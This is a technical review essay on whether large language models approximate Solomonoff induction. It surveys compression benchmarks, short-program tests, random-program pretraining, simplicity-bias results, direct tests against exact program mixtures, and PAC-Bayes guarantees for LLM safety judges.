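Large language models compress text far better than ordinary compressors, and some also compress pictures and speech well after training mainly on text. Several researchers conclude that such models approximate Solomonoff's predictor. The argument is strongest for networks trained on the output of random programs. For ordinary language models, it relies on assumptions that nobody has verified. The direct tests so far count against it, though they are weaker evidence than their headline numbers make them appear.

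### Compression beyond text

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues combined the language model Chinchilla 70B with an arithmetic coder and used it to compress data in 2,048-byte pieces. According to their abstract, it compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. PNG, an image format, compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a 2026 review by Tim Genewein, Jordi Grau-Moya, Marcus Hutter and others, gives 48.0% for images and 21.0% for speech with the same model, which is still better compression than PNG and FLAC achieved.

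Chinchilla's weights stayed fixed, so it had to pick up the regularities of each piece from the bytes it had already processed. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia couldn't do this. The largest, with 3.2 million parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 17.0% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the photographs. A network can therefore compress text well without learning anything that helps with other data.

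These figures leave out the model, which the receiver also needs. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compresses the gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary compressor LZMA2. But its weights take up 14 gigabytes, which brings the total to 1,408.9%. The weights stay the same size however much text is compressed. At these rates, Llama 2 saves 0.141 gigabytes more than LZMA2 on each gigabyte, so its total, including the weights, would become smaller than LZMA2's after about 100 gigabytes of similar text.

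In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for networks small enough to beat standard compressors even when the networks' parameters count toward the compressed size. They trained networks on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or mixtures of these. According to the review, networks with up to 20 million parameters met this test on a gigabyte of data, but only for kinds of data they had trained on. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues found that transfer to other kinds was generally weak. The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data therefore seems to appear somewhere between 20 million and a few billion parameters, although the two studies also used different training data.

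*Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extends the measurement to language models that use tools. The sender and receiver share the model and its tools, so the measurement counts only the message the receiver needs to rebuild the target. Tools, rules or retrieved documents shortened that message in all five settings tested. The reduction measures how useful a component is, but not what the model has learned. A program that rules out illegal chess moves shortens the message for a game even if the model doesn't know the rules. Qin and Zhang also cite a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that models' scores on other tasks rise almost linearly with how well they compress.

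### Asking for a short program

A network used as a compressor supplies probabilities for the data rather than a program that generates it. In the KoLMogorov Test (Yoran and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives a sequence and must write the shortest program that prints it. The sequences are either real data (text, audio and DNA) or synthetic data produced by random programs. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both released in 2024, did poorly on both kinds. Models that the researchers trained for the task did better on synthetic sequences, but the gains carried over poorly to real data.

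A model can predict the next token very well and still be unable to write a short program that generates a given sequence. Llama 3.1 405B, which needs only about 0.54 bits per byte on public text, is an example. Asking for a short program is a harsh test on natural data, though, because most of the information in a recording is noise, and there may be no short program that reproduces it.

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) used compression to solve puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "shift every object one cell to the right", and the solver must fill in the missing half of another pair. Their system, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle at hand.

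CompressARC searches for a short description of the known grids. It draws random numbers and passes them through a network, which outputs a probability for each colour in each cell. Specifying the random numbers adds the KL divergence between the distribution the system has learned for them and a standard one to the description's length, and specifying the known colours adds their log loss. Training reduces this length over 2,000 steps, which take about 20 minutes. The missing grid adds nothing to the length, so the system fills it with the colours the description implies.

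This method solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. Standard networks, also trained on one puzzle at a time but to turn inputs into outputs, solved 0.75%. Systems based on language models had already reached 87.5% on the benchmark, but they had learned from vast amounts of other data. The experiment shows that a short description of a handful of examples can extend correctly to a new one.

However, much of the success comes from the network's design. Liao and Gu built it so that rotating, reflecting or recolouring a puzzle doesn't change its description length, and gave it operations such as shifting a grid by one cell. In Solomonoff's terms, they chose a machine on which the rules of such puzzles have short programs. The description length also leaves out the network's weights, which would take about 1.2 million bits at 16 bits each, far more than a puzzle itself takes, so CompressARC is not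 a working compressor in the Hutter Prize's sense.

### Networks trained on random programs

The best case for a link with Solomonoff induction starts from the choice of training data. Suppose a network trains on many sequences of coin flips, each from a new coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. By Gibbs' inequality, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the mixture of all these coins, which predicts by Laplace's rule. A network that reaches this minimum must learn each new coin's bias from the flips it has seen, even though its weights no longer change. After seven heads in ten flips, it must give heads a probability of 8/12.

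Networks can do this in practice. Genewein and colleagues, whose review mostly covers their own group's work, report that in a 2020 experiment by Mikulik and colleagues, recurrent networks matched the exact predictions for coin flips. The networks' internal states corresponded to counts of heads and tails. In later experiments, networks came within about 0.01 nats of the exact method over 256 flips, even though the coin's bias changed at unknown times. Networks also matched the best possible predictor for a class of Markov sources whose order varies with the context.

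On those Markov sources, transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols failed badly on sequences of 1,024, while the exact method worked at any length. So a network can match the mixture's predictions almost perfectly on data like its training data without following a procedure that works in general.

In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues replaced the coins with random programs. They fed random bits to a universal machine and trained networks on the output. They had to limit the programs' length and running time, but they proved that the resulting distribution approaches a rescaled version of M as these limits rise. Most random programs print something trivial, so the researchers also sampled programs from a simple Markov model that favours well-formed code, which made non-trivial programs 137 times as common. They proved that such uneven sampling still yields a universal prior, but for a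 different universal machine. The trained networks compressed better on algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, and on Markov data.

Nobody can check how close these networks came to M. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) points out that sampling programs doesn't reveal the ideal predictions, so the networks could only be compared with a loose upper bound on the ideal log loss. The training data seem to have practical value, though. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) reports that training on the output of random computations, before any real data are available, helps with later tasks.

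Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary language models. They regard internet text as a heavily biased approximation to a universal distribution because it comes from a huge variety of sources. In *Understanding is Compression*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) go further, saying that large models make it possible to "bypass" Solomonoff's uncomputable prior, M. But a network that minimizes its loss matches whatever mixture produced its training data, which is M only if the data came from M. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that human writing doesn't include the output of every computable source, and they say the remaining gap is still large and will never close completely.

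*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how much a tiny gap in average loss can matter. Suppose a program always prints the same sequence, and the mixture gives the opening of that sequence a probability of one in a million. A second predictor copies the mixture everywhere, except that it guesses at random for the 1,000 symbols after this opening. This adds at most one bit of loss per symbol, but only on one training sequence in a million, so the average loss per sequence rises by at most 0.001 bits. But when the program is the actual source, the second predictor guesses at random 1,000 times in a row.

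A predictor's extra error on a given source can provably be as large as its average excess loss divided by the source's weight, up to a constant factor. For M, the weight of a source μ is roughly 2 to the minus K(μ), so an approximation's extra error can grow exponentially with the source's complexity, while M's own error grows only in proportion to it. Averaged over sources by their weights in the training data, however, the extra error is at most a constant times the excess loss. An approximation to M can therefore predict very well on average and still lack the guarantee for every computable source that makes M universal.

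### Does ordinary training favour short programs?

Other researchers argue from the network or the training method instead of the data. Young and Witbrock (2024) proposed modeling transformers as bounded approximations to Solomonoff induction. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), Wan and Mei argue that minimizing the usual training loss approximates Solomonoff's prior.

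Wan and Mei use arithmetic coding to turn a trained model into programs that count towards Solomonoff's prior, M. By dominance, M gives each string at least the language model's probability multiplied by a fixed factor that depends on the model's size. Lower training loss therefore raises a lower bound on M for the training text. But any computable predictor gives such a bound, and M's true value may be much higher. According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of the argument explicitly assumes that the constructed prior is already close to Solomonoff's. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that every computable method approximates some version of M, which was Sterkenburg's objection.

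Training might also favour simple functions. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks with random weights are biased towards simple functions of binary inputs. The bias is strong enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions, and together with structured data it explains much of the networks' success in learning functions of binary inputs.

Developers usually train networks with weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) considers transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, have unlimited memory and store each weight with fixed precision. He proves that if the shortest program for a function has K bits, the smallest possible total weight of such a transformer that computes it is about K/log₂ K, measured in units of the smallest non-zero weight. For a million-bit program, this is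 about 50,000. The logarithm appears because most of the information lies in which weights are non-zero, and specifying the position of each one takes about log₂ K bits.

A network that best balanced fitting the data against keeping its weights small would therefore compress about as well as the best two-part description. Shaw and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that other training objectives for transformers achieve optimal compression, up to a constant, as the limits on the network's resources rise. Both results concern the best possible network, which training may not find. Even that network would correspond to a single short program, and a predictor that relies on one such program can take exponentially longer than M to become accurate. Musat also found it unlikely that random weights, chosen in the usual ways, give functions roughly the probabilities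 that Solomonoff's prior would.

### Testing models against a simple code

We can test whether a model makes Bayesian predictions without knowing its prior. If the order of coin flips carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's probability of heads must equal the average of its possible values after the next flip, weighted by the probabilities it currently gives heads and tails. After seven heads in ten flips, for example, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. The average of these, weighted by 2/3 and 1/3, is again 2/3. Genewein and colleagues report that Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this condition in leading language models. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the minimum of the training loss, which real models don't reach.

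Zenil and colleagues tested the comparison with Solomonoff more directly in 2026. They listed 177,591 programs that each print a fixed sequence of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat one digit or a block of up to five, and others calculate each digit from the previous one or two. Their description lengths range from 3.58 bits for "print 1 forever" to 20.43 bits for the most complex rules. Weighting the programs by these lengths gives a small mixture, similar to Solomonoff's, that a computer can calculate exactly.

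They then added the KT rule, which ignores the order of the digits, to the mixture with a weight of 0.10. The mixture's code can therefore be at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, longer than the rule's. In their measurements, the difference came within a hundredth of a bit of this limit.

The researchers gave digit sequences to 26 language models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. At each step, they rescaled the model's probabilities for the three digits to add up to one. They then measured how many more bits each model needed than the KT rule on the sequence where it did worst. After 24 digits, the gap was 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 for the median and 128 for the worst. These gaps are large, since sending 24 digits without any model takes only 38 bits.

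The models clearly lack this particular mixture's guarantee, but the 3.32-bit figure comes from the weight the researchers chose for the KT rule. M itself may do worse than the KT rule by the length of a program for that rule, which on an ordinary machine is probably much more than 3.32 bits, so M could fail this test too. Zenil and colleagues recognise that a model might have the same kind of guarantee with a larger constant.

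Whether the shortfall stops growing is more informative. Among the models followed for 256 digits, the three closest to the limit had shortfalls that levelled off at between about 7 and 13 bits, as a mixture's would if it gave the KT rule a weight between roughly 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The shortfalls of three others kept growing, but more slowly than the number of digits, so if that trend continued, their loss per digit would still approach that of the KT rule. No finite test can rule out that these shortfalls eventually stop growing, but they showed no sign of it.

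How the researchers presented the digits also affected the results. Models placed up to 83% of their probability on tokens other than the three digits, and rescaling discarded that share. In a separate measurement of how strongly the models favoured short programs, one family seemed to move towards the program mixture as the models got larger, and another seemed to move away from it. Much of the trend towards the mixture disappeared when the researchers put a space after each digit, and they drew no conclusion about size.

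Zenil and colleagues also found that most models' predictions didn't fit any weighting of the 177,591 programs. This is weak evidence against Solomonoff's theory as a description of the models, because M covers every program and would fail the same check. They say that any model not confined to their list must fail it.

The paper recommends rival methods that Zenil helped develop, which estimate complexity by running large numbers of small programs. In its comparison, predictors were given 16 bits generated by a hidden rule and had to predict the bits that followed. A mixture over a list of candidate rules, weighted by program length, got 65% of them right, while a small transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54%. The comparison favours the mixture, because the researchers drew the hidden rules from the same list. A mixture that ignored program length got 75%, so the advantage came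 from having the right candidates and not from preferring short programs.

Ozelim and Zenil's study, from the same group, covers much larger models. It includes 105 combinations of models and settings, including open models with up to 675 billion parameters and leading commercial ones. The researchers ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a tiny universal machine, so they could calculate exactly what a Solomonoff-style mixture of these programs would predict from a few examples of a program's input and output.

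The best models gave the right answer up to 92% of the time. But of the 46 combinations for which probabilities were available, 45 gave predictions further from the mixture's than those of a simple predictor that gives 0, 1 and "end" equal probabilities at every step. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the mixture. As they received more examples, models also lost one solved task for every two they gained, while the mixture lost one for every nine.

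Nobody had told the models which machine produced the examples or how to weight its programs. Ozelim and Zenil emphasise that the models' distance from the mixture therefore combines the effects of poor updating and a different, possibly reasonable prior. They try to separate the two with the usual limit on a mixture's loss, which holds for every prior. In 86.7% of about 24,000 runs, the models lost more than 10 bits on the output of a deterministic program, so a mixture that behaved like them would have to give that program a weight below one in a thousand. These sequences are too short to rule out such a prior, but a predictor that gives simple programs so little weight has a weaker guarantee for them than Solomonoff's theory would suggest.

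### Compressing the model instead of the data

All these scores measure how well a model compresses data. We can also compress the model itself to find out whether its results on the training data will carry over to new data of the same kind. A network can reach a very low loss on a text by storing it, but then the network's description must be about as long as the compressed text. If the description is much shorter, a good fit is unlikely to be luck, because there are too few short descriptions for one to fit by chance.

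For example, suppose a classifier is wrong 10% of the time. The probability that it gets 1,000 independent examples right is 0.9^1000, or about 2^(−152). There are at most 2^80 classifiers with 80-bit descriptions, so the probability that any of them with an error rate of at least 10% gets every example right is at most about 2^(−72). With 200-bit descriptions, the same calculation gives an upper bound above one, which doesn't constrain the probability.

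PAC-Bayes bounds extend this reasoning to classifiers that make some mistakes on the training data. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply them to language models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. They start from an existing judge, with 8 billion parameters in one case, and train only a tiny adjustment to it. The smallest adjustment has a two-bit number for each of 32 layers and one 16-bit scale that all the layers share, for a total of 80 bits. A separate scale for each layer would bring the total to 576 bits.

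Suppose the adjusted judge is wrong on 10% of 10,000 training examples. By the researchers' formula, with 95% confidence, its true error rate is at most about 14% if the adjustment takes 80 bits, and at most about 21% if it takes 576 bits. This guarantee doesn't require setting any examples aside for testing. The researchers found that its quality depended more on the complexity of the adjustment than on the size of the original model.

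The original model's billions of parameters don't count because the researchers fixed them before drawing the examples. The bound uses a version of Solomonoff's prior in which the original model is part of the machine, much as machine V had the record s built in. This choice is arbitrary, but the bound holds for any machine chosen in advance. A poor choice only makes the adjustment longer and the bound weaker.

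The guarantee covers the average error on independent examples from the same source. The researchers have to recalculate it if the prompts or the model being supervised changes. The guarantee holds whether the judge recognises dangerous answers or reacts to words that usually accompany them.

Lamb and colleagues also cite earlier bounds of this kind for language models, which limit how much higher the next-token loss can be on new text than on the training text. These bounds can't show how far the loss is above the entropy of the text, so even a tight bound doesn't establish that the model's probabilities are close to the true ones.
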